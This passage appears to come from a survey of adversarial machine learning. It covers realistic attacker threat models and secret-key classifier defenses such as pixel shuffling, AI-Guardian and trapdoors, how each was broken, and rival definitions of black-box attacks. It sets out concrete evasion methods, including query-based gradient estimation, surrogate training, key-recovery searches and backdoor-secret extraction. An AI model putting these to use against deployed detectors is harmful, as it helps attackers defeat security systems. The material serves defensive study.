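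However, skilled attackers can evade a model without knowing how it works. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest in which entrants had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, so that seven detectors would each give them a phishing probability below 0.1. The entrants saw only the probabilities. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector, and one person working alone did so in 12 days, with 608 queries and a good knowledge of web pages. In a malware contest the year before, the winners hid each of 50 malicious programs inside another program, and all 50 evaded every detector. These results support the claim that attackers don't need gradients, and they give little reason to think that keeping a model secret makes it safe.

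Security firms nevertheless rely on secrecy, and their customers usually cannot inspect the features or the model. In a talk urging researchers to attack real systems, Carlini (2021) said that attacking malware detectors is novel partly because the attacker has almost no query access and does not know the feature extraction or the model. Kerckhoffs's principle allows this secrecy, since it says only that a system must not *require* it. A firm can hide its features to make more work for attackers without counting that work as part of the guaranteed robustness.

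The firms' main argument is about cost. In a public exchange in July 2022, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part of an attack was building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious common mark, not computing an adversarial example. He bet that if someone used most of the published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within hours. Battista Biggio replied that researchers had meant only to show that some designs, such as deep learning on a file's raw bytes, were much less secure than others, and had never meant to bypass a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues think both had a point, because Berlin was talking about mass attacks and researchers often study subtle ones. The cost argument also depends on skilled work being expensive, and AI systems that carry out attacks may change that.

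Less informed attackers have smaller measured effects than those reported in the white-box literature. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) tested phishing-website detectors against 12 evasion attacks, and the realistic attempts degraded performance by 3–10%. They describe some detectors as immune to the most realistic attacks, but their evidence is only that the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (2022) places real attackers between full knowledge and none, which fits the contests better than either extreme.

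*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders have neither the gradients of such a system nor a way to query it, and its features depend on each other too closely for an attacker to set them freely. The paper concludes that the drawbacks of most defenses against gradient-based attacks outweigh their benefits in this field. However, it cites earlier work led by Apruzzese for its statement that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, so it adds little independent evidence about attackers.

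### How much access companies give outsiders

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They ran the survey between April and July 2023 and recruited respondents through social media, personal contacts and online communities. Respondents said whether third parties could access the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs in one of their projects.

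Only 4.1% reported giving outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, as white-box evasion requires. For black-box evasion, where the attacker can submit inputs but does not have the model, the figure was 34.6%. Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that respondents allowed with the smallest number that 11 published black-box attacks had needed:

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
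|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The other 19.1% did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on the range that is rarest in practice. The mismatch is smaller than it appears in the table, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher, and about 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000.

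The survey records the access that companies intend to give, but an attacker may get more through a leak or theft. An outsider can also come close to white-box access without either. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned a third-party model, meaning that they trained it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can download it and start with the right architecture and roughly the right parameters. The moderate grey-box attacker in the SHIELD study lacked this advantage.

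### Which attackers need small changes

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes to an input imperceptible, and found no compelling example. Yet most papers on defenses give the attacker a randomly chosen image and allow only a small change to it, and many justify this threat model by the danger of changes that people cannot see.

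Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must evade software that recognizes the broadcast, but the viewers want the stream to work and will tolerate odd cropping or footage filmed from a television screen. Spammers can create an image from scratch. Anyone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which requires no machine learning and works in any light. In many such cases a subtle change would help, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who couldn't make one would make an obvious change instead. Carlini and colleagues say that real attackers may have little financial motive to interfere with self-driving cars.

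Gilmer and colleagues also tested a classifier of handwritten digits, then the state of the art in robustness. Its designers had trained it to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had broken it within that limit. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, its accuracy fell to 0%, although a person could still read every digit. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle and tried again until the classifier erred. This took a median of six queries and required no knowledge of the parameters, the architecture or the training data.

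### Does a white-box test bound the damage?

White-box tests give an upper bound on the damage from real attackers only if the white-box attacker and the real ones have the same limits, as the digit experiment shows. Real attackers usually know less than a white-box attacker but can often change the input more than the perturbation budget allows. Neither set of attacks then contains the other, so robustness within the budget does not put an upper bound on the harm real attackers can do. The usual defense of white-box tests, that they are meant to give such a bound rather than portray a typical attacker, overlooks this difference.

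Carlini and colleagues make a more limited claim for small-change threat models. They accept that a model robust to small changes may not be robust to realistic attacks, but consider it almost certain that a model which is not robust to small changes will also fail against realistic attacks. This is convincing when the realistic attacker is allowed larger changes, because they can also make small ones. It is less convincing when the attacker doesn't have the model, because they may struggle to find an adversarial example even if one exists. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that such an attacker could try random changes to a file and keep the best, instead of using the gradient to choose which parts to change. This requires some feedback, from the target or a surrogate, and probably more attempts.

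Preparing for the worst case can also make a classifier less accurate on normal inputs. Suppose a defense lowers accuracy by c on normal inputs and raises it by g on attacked ones, and a share p of all inputs come from attackers. The defense improves overall accuracy only if pg > (1 − p)c, which means p > c/(c + g). In a published comparison reproduced by Gilmer and colleagues, p had to be at least 7.1% for the defended model to be the better choice. That comparison used a 10-step attack, and a stronger one might have reduced g and raised the threshold. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful, so a defender who fears one disastrous error would accept a lower threshold.

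*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) raises a similar doubt about whether enough attackers exist. The paper reviews cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, and argues that because some of the attacks on real systems were carried out by academics without malice, it is unclear who else would want to attack those systems.

White-box access is nonetheless ordinary for some systems. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sun and colleagues, which found that 41% of mobile apps that use machine learning did not protect their models at all. They add that attackers can easily get full knowledge of open-source systems such as OpenPilot, which steers cars. Anyone can mount a white-box attack on a model they can download, but an outsider who knows every parameter of Facebook's spam filter is still a hypothetical worst case.

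An anonymous reviewer of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* thought it reasonable to claim robustness against attackers who can only send queries, but unreasonable to offer a defense that works only because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues called the observation legitimate. They would welcome defenses that withstand attackers with perfect knowledge, but think it unfair to reject a paper merely for assuming a less informed attacker if it shows that the threat is likely. A defender could therefore withhold the model's parameters and cap the number of queries, as long as the people who test the defense know how it works.

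## Defenses that rely on a secret key

Several research groups have built classifiers in which everything is public except a key. The defender chooses a transformation t that takes an image x and a key K, then trains a network f on transformed images, so the system classifies x as f(t(x, K)). An attacker without K can't run an exact copy of the system, so they can't compute its gradient. K stays the same until the defender retrains, unlike randomness that the system draws again for every query.

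### Shuffling pixels

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, used the key to randomly shuffle all the pixels of an image. They tested this on grayscale images of handwritten digits and clothing, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. A shuffled digit looks like noise to a person, but a network can still learn from it because the key shuffles every image the same way.

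Taran and colleagues assume a grey-box attacker who knows the architecture, has the training and test data, and sees the class that the system returns for any input. The attacker doesn't have the key and can't see the shuffled images inside the system. Taran and colleagues admit that access to those images would make the key easy to discover.

On 1,000 digits, Carlini and Wagner's attack raised an undefended network's error rate from 1% to 100%. The keyed network's error rate rose from 3% to between 8.6% and 14.5%, depending on how the attack measured distance. With the fast gradient sign method, the error rate was 92.1% for the undefended network and 18% for the keyed one.

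These tests used a weaker attacker than the threat model allows. Taran and colleagues appear to have built the adversarial examples on the undefended network and then submitted them to the keyed one, as an oblivious attacker would. Their threat model lets the attacker submit inputs and see the answers, but they left gradient-free attacks to future work.

Shuffling a whole image also destroys the local patterns that image classifiers rely on. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, it reduces accuracy on clean images to about 65%. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*, therefore shuffled only within small blocks:

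1. Divide the image into blocks of M × M pixels. Each pixel has three color values, so a block has 3M² values.
2. Use the key to generate one random order for 3M² values.
3. Rearrange the values in every block in that order, leaving the blocks where they are.
4. Train the network on the shuffled images, and shuffle every test image with the same key.

With 4 × 4 blocks, the network classified 91.55% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Larger blocks lowered accuracy further, to 73.5% with 16 × 16 blocks.

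In the threat model that AprilPyone and Kiya call white-box, the attacker has the parameters, the training data and the algorithm, but not the key. The attacker shuffles an image with a guessed key, follows the network's gradient, and unshuffles the result with the same guess. The attack lowered accuracy only to 89.66% with a budget of 8 out of 255, and to 61.6% with a budget of 32.

*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, a longer paper by AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), added two other transformations. Bit flipping changes half of the values in each block from v to 255 − v, and the key determines which half. FFX encryption replaces half of the values using a scrambled lookup table. With FFX, accuracy was 92.3% on clean images and 91.5% under attack, compared with 46.4% under attack for an adversarially trained network. That comparison favors the keyed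 network, because its attacker lacked the key and the adversarially trained network had no secret key.

Shuffling hides adversarial examples without removing any. It moves values around but does not change them, so the largest difference between two images stays the same:

‖t(x, K) − t(x′, K)‖∞ = ‖x − x′‖∞

If the network f misclassifies some image z within ε of the shuffled image t(x, K), anyone with the key can unshuffle z to get an image within ε of x that fools the whole system. The same is true of bit flipping. These two defenses are therefore more robust than f itself only to the extent that attackers can't find the adversarial examples without K.

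### Keys elsewhere in the classifier

Some designs put the key inside the network. *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) attaches a polynomial and a limit, such as 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6, to each convolutional layer, where x is a value the layer computes. Training penalizes values that break the limit. If an input produces such a value after training, the system raises an alarm. The coefficients and the limit are part of the key, which also sets random scaling factors in each layer.

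Sitatapatra is meant to stop an attack developed on one device from working on others. A criminal might buy a cheap home security camera, find images that fool it, and use them against a bank's camera that runs the same network. If the two cameras have different keys, they should make different mistakes. In one test on CIFAR-10, examples built on one network with the DeepFool attack left a second network with 27% accuracy when neither had a key, and 76% when they had different keys.

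In *The Taboo Trap*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used secret limits on the network's internal values in a detector that needs less computation. They say that attacks which improve an example over many steps can break it, and that they aimed to stop only attacks that need little computation.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2018) uses a secret random bit string for each class as the key. The network learns to output the string for the input's class, and the system rejects any input whose output matches no class. It rejected or correctly classified 94–99% of adversarial digits. But Zhao and colleagues built those digits to fool the original network, and none of the attacks tried to produce a valid string.

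### Why counting keys is not enough

Defenders often point to the number of possible keys. A block of 16 gray pixels has 16! ≈ 2.1 × 10¹³ possible orders. A 4 × 4 color block has 48 values, and 48! is about 1.2 × 10⁶¹, far more than the number of 128-bit keys. (The real number may be smaller. If the software generates the order from a 32-bit seed, an attacker has at most 4.3 billion orders to try.)

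The count matters only if the attacker needs the right key, and a small example shows why they may not. Suppose a block has four pixels, p₁ to p₄, and the network's score for the wrong class is q₁ − q₂ + q₃ − q₄, where the q's are the values after shuffling. The secret order is 3, 1, 4, 2, so the score is really p₃ − p₁ + p₄ − p₂. The attacker knows the formula in terms of the q's but not the order, and may change each pixel by 8. With the right key, they would raise pixels 3 and 4 and lower pixels 1 and 2, which adds 32 to the score. There are 4! = 24 keys they might guess:

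| Keys | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| 4, including the right one | +32 |
| 16 | 0 |
| 4 | −32 |

A random guess has a 1 in 24 chance of being the right key but a 1 in 6 chance of producing a perfect attack. With 16 pixels and the same alternating signs, the 2.1 × 10¹³ possible pixel orders produce only 16!/(8! × 8!) = 12,870 different attacks. Real networks are not this simple, but they may also respond the same way to many different keys.

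The strength of a secret-key defense depends on the probability p that an example built with a wrong key fools the system that uses the right one. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 1/p attempts on average, or 20 at p = 5%, regardless of the number of possible keys. In practice, attempts are not independent, because some images are harder to attack than others.

AprilPyone and Kiya's own results for bit flipping show that more keys need not mean more security. If a block has n values, there are n!/((n/2)!)² ways to choose which half to invert. They attacked 1,000 images with guessed keys and a budget of 8 out of 255:

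| Block size | Possible keys | Attack success with a guessed key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 924 | 9.6% |
| 4 × 4 | 3 × 10¹³ | 4.6% |
| 8 × 8 | 4 × 10⁵⁶ | 84.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 4 × 10²²⁹ | 99.0% |

With the largest blocks, the attacker had essentially no chance of guessing the key and almost always succeeded without it.

*Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) found the same pattern with pixel shuffling. The defender fine-tuned a public network on shuffled images from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacker fine-tuned the same public network with a guessed key and used the result as a surrogate, with a perturbation budget of 4 out of 255. When the defender had updated every parameter, accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher. When the defender had used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added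 parameters, accuracy was 51.6% with 4 × 4 blocks, 7.6% with 8 × 8 blocks and 0.7% with 16 × 16 blocks. A 16 × 16 block has 768! possible orders, a number with more than 1,800 digits. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA did not fully adapt the network's first layer to the shuffling, which would have left networks with different keys too similar.

Sitatapatra has a similar weakness. Adversarial examples built for a network with the polynomial 2x² + 4x + 5 worked almost as well on one with 2x² + 3x + 5, but not the other way round. A defender who counts these as two keys overstates the number of different classifiers.

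### Four ways to test a keyed classifier

An evaluator therefore has to test whether an attacker can succeed without the key, as well as whether they can find it. For CIFAR-10 and 4 × 4 blocks, AprilPyone and Kiya report these success rates:

| Attack | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack with a guessed key | 3.3% | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| Surrogate trained with the attacker's own key | 5.1% | 1.5% | 6.4% |
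| Gradient averaged over 30 keys | 1.7% | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| Random search for the key, one image at a time | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Improving a guessed key by swaps | 3.7% | 77.8% | 3.3% |

**Guessed keys.** Testing a defense against a single guessed key is a weak test, since an attacker can guess many keys and keep whichever works best on a surrogate. The ImageNet results also include a hardness inversion. The fully fine-tuned network with 4 × 4 blocks had 81.5% accuracy under the guessed-key attack but 78.8% under an attack that ignored the key and used the original public network, so the defense's accuracy under attack is at most 78.8%.

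**Averaging over keys.** An attacker who doesn't know K can look for a change that works for many keys at once by computing the gradient under each of 30 keys and following the sum. This would fail in the four-pixel example, because each pixel has a plus sign under half of the keys and a minus sign under the other half, so the sum is zero. Something similar may explain the low figures in the table. Another possible reason is that all 30 gradients came from one network, which was trained for a different key and is inaccurate on wrongly shuffled images. A stronger test would train a separate surrogate for each of the 30 keys and look for a change that fools all of them.

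An attacker who can submit images to the real system doesn't need to know the key, because the system applies it for them. AprilPyone and Kiya ran three query-based attacks, but assumed that attackers see only outputs produced with their own key, never with the right one. This assumption fits a service that requires each user to supply the key, but not the other use they propose, in which the key is stored in a self-driving car. Anyone who can show images to the car and observe its response gets answers produced with the right key.

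Shumailov and colleagues tested such an attack on Sitatapatra. Their attacker estimated the gradient by changing one input value at a time and watching the output, which takes about 3,000 queries per step for a small color image. On one of their CIFAR-10 networks, 50 steps reduced accuracy to 0%. They acknowledge that anyone who can observe a device's inputs and outputs can fool that device, and claim only that the examples will not transfer to a device with another key. This claim was only partly true, because the same images reduced the accuracy of a network with a different key from 90% to 44%, and its detector flagged only about 2% of them.

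**Recovering the key.** Random search did badly in the table, but the version that used one image was poorly designed. It stopped as soon as a guessed key made the network classify that image correctly, which would happen by chance about once in ten tries with ten classes. In the better search in the last row, the attacker starts with a random key, swaps two of its entries, and keeps the swap if the network becomes more accurate on a batch of 128 images. A block with 48 values has 1,128 possible swaps, and the search goes through them ten times, so it needs at most 11,280 tests. This search defeated bit flipping, which has 3 × 10¹³ possible keys, on 77.8% of images.

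The search works because a nearly correct key makes the network nearly as accurate as the correct key does, so the attacker can tell from the accuracy when they are getting closer. AprilPyone and Kiya reply that the search is possible only when the attacker has the network's parameters, and that a recovered key works for only one model. But under their own white-box threat model, the attacker has the parameters. Pixel shuffling and FFX resisted this search, but a better one might succeed.

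### AI-Guardian

*AI-Guardian* (Zhu, Zhang and Chen, 2023) uses a backdoor as the key. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a particular pattern in the input triggers. In every image, the system pastes a secret pattern Z over the pixels selected by a secret mask M. The network learns to classify images normally when the pattern is absent, and to answer from a secret rearrangement P of the classes when it is present. For example, it might label a 3 with the pattern as a 7, and the system would then translate the 7 back into a 3. Zhu and colleagues found that the backdoor usually overrode an adversarial change. They reported that the average success rate of attacks fell from 97.3% to 3.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.9%.

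The secret was M, Z and P together. Zhu and colleagues argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to get the pattern, since it was stored and applied only there. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered all three parts without hacking anything. His attacker had the network without the pattern, including its gradients, and could query the defended system and see its logits. The attack had three steps:

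1. To find the mask, submit a black image and then one image for each pixel with only that pixel lit. If the logits don't change, the system must be covering that pixel. This takes 785 queries for a 28 × 28 image.
2. To find the rearrangement, take each pair of classes and search briefly for a single change that turns images of one class into the other. The change is easiest to find for the pair that the backdoor links. This requires no queries.
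3. To find the pattern, start with a guess and adjust it by gradient descent until a copy of the system gives the same logits as the real one. About 78 answers are enough, and the attacker can reuse those from the first step.

Carlini trained 100 models for each step, with random secrets, and recovered the secret every time. On the models that Zhu and colleagues had released, the full attack then forced a chosen wrong answer on 92% of images and reduced accuracy to 0%, with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code from his instructions, though he thought that writing it by hand would have been faster.

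Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that the attack fooled their defense. A server that returned only the predicted class would have blocked the first step as Carlini describes it, because lighting one pixel rarely changes the class. But Carlini had also developed an attack that used no queries, and he says it worked well, though less well than the query-based one. Hiding the logits would therefore not have been enough, because the network itself leaked information about the secret.

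Carlini criticized the original evaluation for omitting any attempt to extract the secret, even though the whole defense depended on it. The paper also suggested that users try different patterns but never defined the set of possible keys, so nobody could draw a new key mechanically or measure how the defense performed over random keys.

### The trapdoor defense

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) also planted a backdoor, but used it as bait. They trained the network so that adding a particular change Δ to any image reliably caused an error. An ordinary attack follows the gradient to the easiest error, which is likely to be this trapdoor, or "honeypot". A detector then compares the network's internal values h(x) for an input x with a signature φ, the average of h(x + Δ) over many images. If the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, the system rejects the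 input.

Shan and colleagues claimed robustness under two threat models. In one, the attacker knew everything, and in the other, the attacker had the network but not φ. The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks and 0.76 against the strongest attacks adapted to the defense, which had a perturbation budget 6.3 times as large.

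Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, tested an early version under both threat models in two and a half hours, keeping the budget at 8 out of 255. Knowing φ, he first used a standard attack that tries to cause an error and lower the similarity to φ at the same time, which reduced the AUC to 0.46. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and he could not explain the difference. He then alternated between the two aims, which reduced the AUC to 0.02. With the threshold set to reject 10% of clean images, the detector caught none of the adversarial ones.

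An attacker who lacks φ can estimate it, because the defense works only if ordinary attacks produce images whose internal values resemble φ. The attacker can run an ordinary attack on many images, average the internal values of the results, and use that average in place of φ. This estimate is more accurate when the defense works better. Carlini reports that this method also broke the defense under the second threat model.

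Shan and colleagues responded by adding randomness and extra layers to the version they published in 2020, which mitigated the attack. Carlini did not test that version and called his result a partial break. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues then attacked a version in which the detector ignored a random sample of the network's neurons (*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, 2021). They stayed within the original budget, and Shan and colleagues confirmed that the resulting images evaded detection.

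### How a cryptographic key differs

Keyed classifiers are described in cryptographic terms but lack the guarantees of cryptography. Many encryption schemes come with a proof that anyone who could break them could also, with little more work, solve a specific mathematical problem that researchers believe to be hard. The proof also defines a break precisely, and typically assumes that the attacker can choose messages and see them encrypted. Some widely used ciphers, such as AES, have no such proof, but cryptographers agree on what would count as a break and have looked for one for decades.

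None of these keyed classifiers has a comparable proof, and Zhu and colleagues list the lack of a theoretical guarantee as a limitation. MaungMaung and colleagues cite theoretical work by Garg and others (2020), which suggests that robust learning could use computational hardness. That work supports the general idea but does not show that block-wise shuffling is hard to attack.

For a keyed classifier, such a proof would have to show that finding any adversarial example within the budget is as hard as solving the stated problem. Showing that the key is hard to recover would not be enough. Decrypting a message with the wrong key normally produces nonsense, but two classifiers with different keys learn the same labels from the same pictures, so they may also make the same mistakes.

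Replacing the key also takes more computation. A user can change an encryption key almost instantly, but the owner of a shuffled classifier has to retrain the network. MaungMaung and colleagues needed about 15 hours on four high-end graphics processors for each fully fine-tuned ImageNet model. Fine-tuning with LoRA took about 20 hours on only one processor, but it produced the networks that a guessed key could defeat. The need to retrain makes it harder to meet the condition that a defender can efficiently replace a leaked secret.

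## What counts as a black-box attack

Researchers call an attack black-box when the attacker does not know the classifier's parameters. Such attackers may differ widely in the information and access they have. One may see a few hundred predicted classes, while another gets exact probabilities for a million images of their choice. A third may have the whole training set but no access to the classifier. A defense that stops one of these attackers may fail against another.

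### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked online classifiers without using any knowledge of their architecture or parameters. Their attacker can submit any image and see the predicted class, but has no large training set. The attack uses the predicted classes to train a surrogate:

1. Collect a small set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
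2. Choose an architecture that suits the task.
3. Have the target label every image in the set, and train the surrogate on those labels.
4. For each image x, add a new image x + λ · sign(∇F_c(x)). Here c is the label the target gave x, F_c is the surrogate's output for that class, and λ is the step size. This doubles the set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times, run a white-box attack on the surrogate, and submit the results to the target.

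The new images in step 4 lie in the directions in which the surrogate's output changes fastest, where extra labels are most informative. Papernot and colleagues also tried querying the target with random noise, but the surrogates learned nothing useful from it.

"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" first tested its attack on MetaMind, a service that trained networks on its customers' data. The researchers uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits and got access to a network with 94.97% accuracy. The attack started from 150 other images in the same collection and produced a surrogate with 81.2% accuracy. When the researchers changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, 84.24% of the surrogate's adversarial examples fooled MetaMind's network.

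The 150 images closely resembled the target's training data, so Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. This surrogate misclassified a third of ordinary test digits, yet 78.72% of its adversarial examples fooled the target, so an attacker evidently doesn't need an accurate surrogate.

"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" reports attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries to each, 96.19% of the adversarial examples fooled Amazon's model and 88.94% fooled Google's. Amazon's service also returned probabilities, but the attack discarded them to stay within the paper's threat model.

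### Full scores, partial scores and labels

Other attackers need no surrogate because they improve each image by watching how the target's answers change. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses "black-box" for an attacker who can submit any input and receive the probabilities of all classes. By this definition, the attacker in the MetaMind experiment has less than ordinary black-box access. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) likewise calls attacks "restricted" when they receive less feedback than full scores.

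With full scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient without seeing the network. Let P(x) be the probability of the class the attacker wants, u a random noise image, and σ a small number. The attacker submits x + σu and x − σu and computes

[P(x + σu) − P(x − σu)] / 2σ

This approximates the rate at which the probability rises in the direction u. Multiplying it by u and averaging over many random choices of u gives an estimate of the gradient, which the attacker then follows as usual.

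Ilyas and colleagues argue that real services are often more restrictive, and define three settings to reflect this:

- In the query-limited setting, the attacker sees all the probabilities but can send only a limited number of queries. For example, the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so a million would have cost about $2,400.
- In the partial-information setting, the target returns scores for only the top k classes, as Google Cloud Vision did.
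- In the label-only setting, the target returns the top k labels in order, without scores. Google Photos worked this way when it tagged users' pictures.

A targeted attack is harder when the attacker sees scores only for the top classes. If the attacker wants a network to call a cat a truck, "truck" probably won't be among the top classes for the cat image, so the attacker has no score to improve. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start with a picture of a truck and move it toward the cat image in small steps, keeping "truck" among the top classes. When the network returns no scores, they add random noise to the current image many times and use the ranking of "truck" in the results as a substitute for its probability.

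They tested the attacks on a network trained on ImageNet, with randomly chosen target classes and a perturbation budget of 0.05. For the partial-information and label-only attacks, the network revealed only its top class:

| Feedback | Success rate | Median queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

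Both attackers targeted the same network without knowing its parameters, but the one who saw only the top class needed about 230 times as many queries as the one who saw every probability.

Neither figure is comparable with the 800 queries that Papernot and colleagues sent to Amazon, because their attack was untargeted and had an easier task and a larger perturbation budget. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes a query budget as the maximum number of queries per input, which suits an attacker who works on one image at a time. An attacker who trains a surrogate needs queries only for the training, and can then use the surrogate to craft many images. Papernot and colleagues produced 10,000 adversarial images this way from their 800 queries.

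### Rival definitions

Some attackers never query the target. They train a surrogate on the target's training data, or download one, and submit only the finished adversarial examples. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk et al., 2020), a study of nine defenses, calls this a "pure" black-box attack if the surrogate learns from the original training data and labels. It also uses "black-box" for attackers who send queries, and *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) likewise includes both kinds.

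The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* deliberately departs from this usage. It classifies query-based attacks as grey-box, because the attacker extracts information directly from the target, and reserves "black-box" for transfer attacks. The definitions differ on both queries and data:

| Source | Can a black-box attacker query the target? | Can they have its training data? |
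|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Yes, for labels | No |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Yes, for all probabilities | Not specified |
| Mahmood and colleagues | Yes, but some don't | Yes, all or part |
| Suya and colleagues | Yes, but some don't | Yes, but some don't |
| *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* | No | Unclear |

The survey's scheme is unclear about training data because it classifies transfer attacks as black-box but counts knowledge of part of the dataset as grey-box. An attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's private training set fits both descriptions. The attacker in the MetaMind experiment, who queries the target for labels and then runs a transfer attack, also fits both.

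Researchers disagree partly because some count query access as knowledge and others count it as a capability. The disagreement can give a sentence such as "we tested only black-box attacks" opposite meanings. It would mean that none of the attackers queried the target under the survey's definition, but that all of them did under the definition that Ilyas and colleagues use.

### A taxonomy of 164 attacks

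Suya and colleagues collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, from papers published between 2014 and 2023, and sorted them by what the attacker has. Their taxonomy has four dimensions:

- **Query access** is whether the attacker can query the target before submitting the final image.
- **Feedback** is what each query returns: the predicted class (hard-label), the k highest scores (top-k) or all the scores (full-score).
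- **Data quality** is how far the attacker's data overlaps with the target's training data, in its images or its classes. The overlap can be complete, partial or absent. It is complete if both sets come from the same distribution, even if they share no individual image.
- **Data quantity** is whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

Feedback matters only if the attacker can send queries, so there are four kinds of access and six kinds of data, or 24 combinations. Suya and colleagues found no published attack for half of them:

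| Overlap with the target's data | Amount of data | No queries | Hard-label | Top-k | Full-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Too little | Attacks | Attacks | One attack | Attacks |
| None | Enough | – | – | – | – |
| Partial | Too little | Attacks | – | – | One attack |
| Partial | Enough | – | – | – | – |
| Complete | Too little | Attacks | Attacks | – | Attacks |
| Complete | Enough | Attacks | Attacks | – | Attacks |

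The two entirely empty rows describe an attacker with plenty of data that differs from the target's. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most realistic case. Anyone can gather many roughly similar images from the internet, but few outsiders can draw new examples from the distribution behind a company's private training set. For instance, someone attacking a medical image classifier might have only ImageNet to train on.

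The top-k column contains only one attack, the partial-information attack by Ilyas and colleagues, although services commonly return only their highest scores. This gap matters mainly for targeted attacks. Most untargeted attacks that use full scores need only the score of the true class, which stays the highest until the attack succeeds, so they work unchanged when the target returns only its top score.

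Pretrained models complicate the data dimensions, because an attacker with no images of their own can download a network trained on someone else's. Suya and colleagues classify this attacker as having too little data, and choose the overlap according to the data used to train the downloaded network. The "complete overlap, too little data" row therefore includes both an attacker with a handful of relevant photographs and one with several excellent networks trained on the target's own dataset. The label makes the second attacker look much weaker than they are. Transfer attacks of this kind are the most heavily studied in the taxonomy.

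A defender who keeps the training images private may gain little if someone has published a network trained on similar images. Good public models are common for images, but Suya and colleagues warn that they may not exist in other fields, especially where security is critical. Results that rely on public models may therefore not hold for malware detectors.

The taxonomy also has no dimension for what the attacker knows about the architecture or the defense, so two attackers with the same data and feedback can fall in the same cell even if only one knows that the target compresses its images. That knowledge made a clear difference in the SHIELD study.

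### Comparing attacks that use different information

The empty cells partly reflect what researchers have chosen to study, but Suya and colleagues suspected that some were also technically hard to fill. To find out, they adapted the Square Attack, a random-search method that normally uses full scores, to need only the top score. Like the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, their version starts with an image of the target class and gradually moves it toward the original. They had to add a rule that relaxes the condition for the next step whenever the attack gets stuck.

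In targeted tests with up to 100,000 queries, the adapted attack clearly beat the older top-k attack as the number of queries grew. However, it mostly lost to SignFlip, which uses only the predicted class and keeps the target class in first place throughout.

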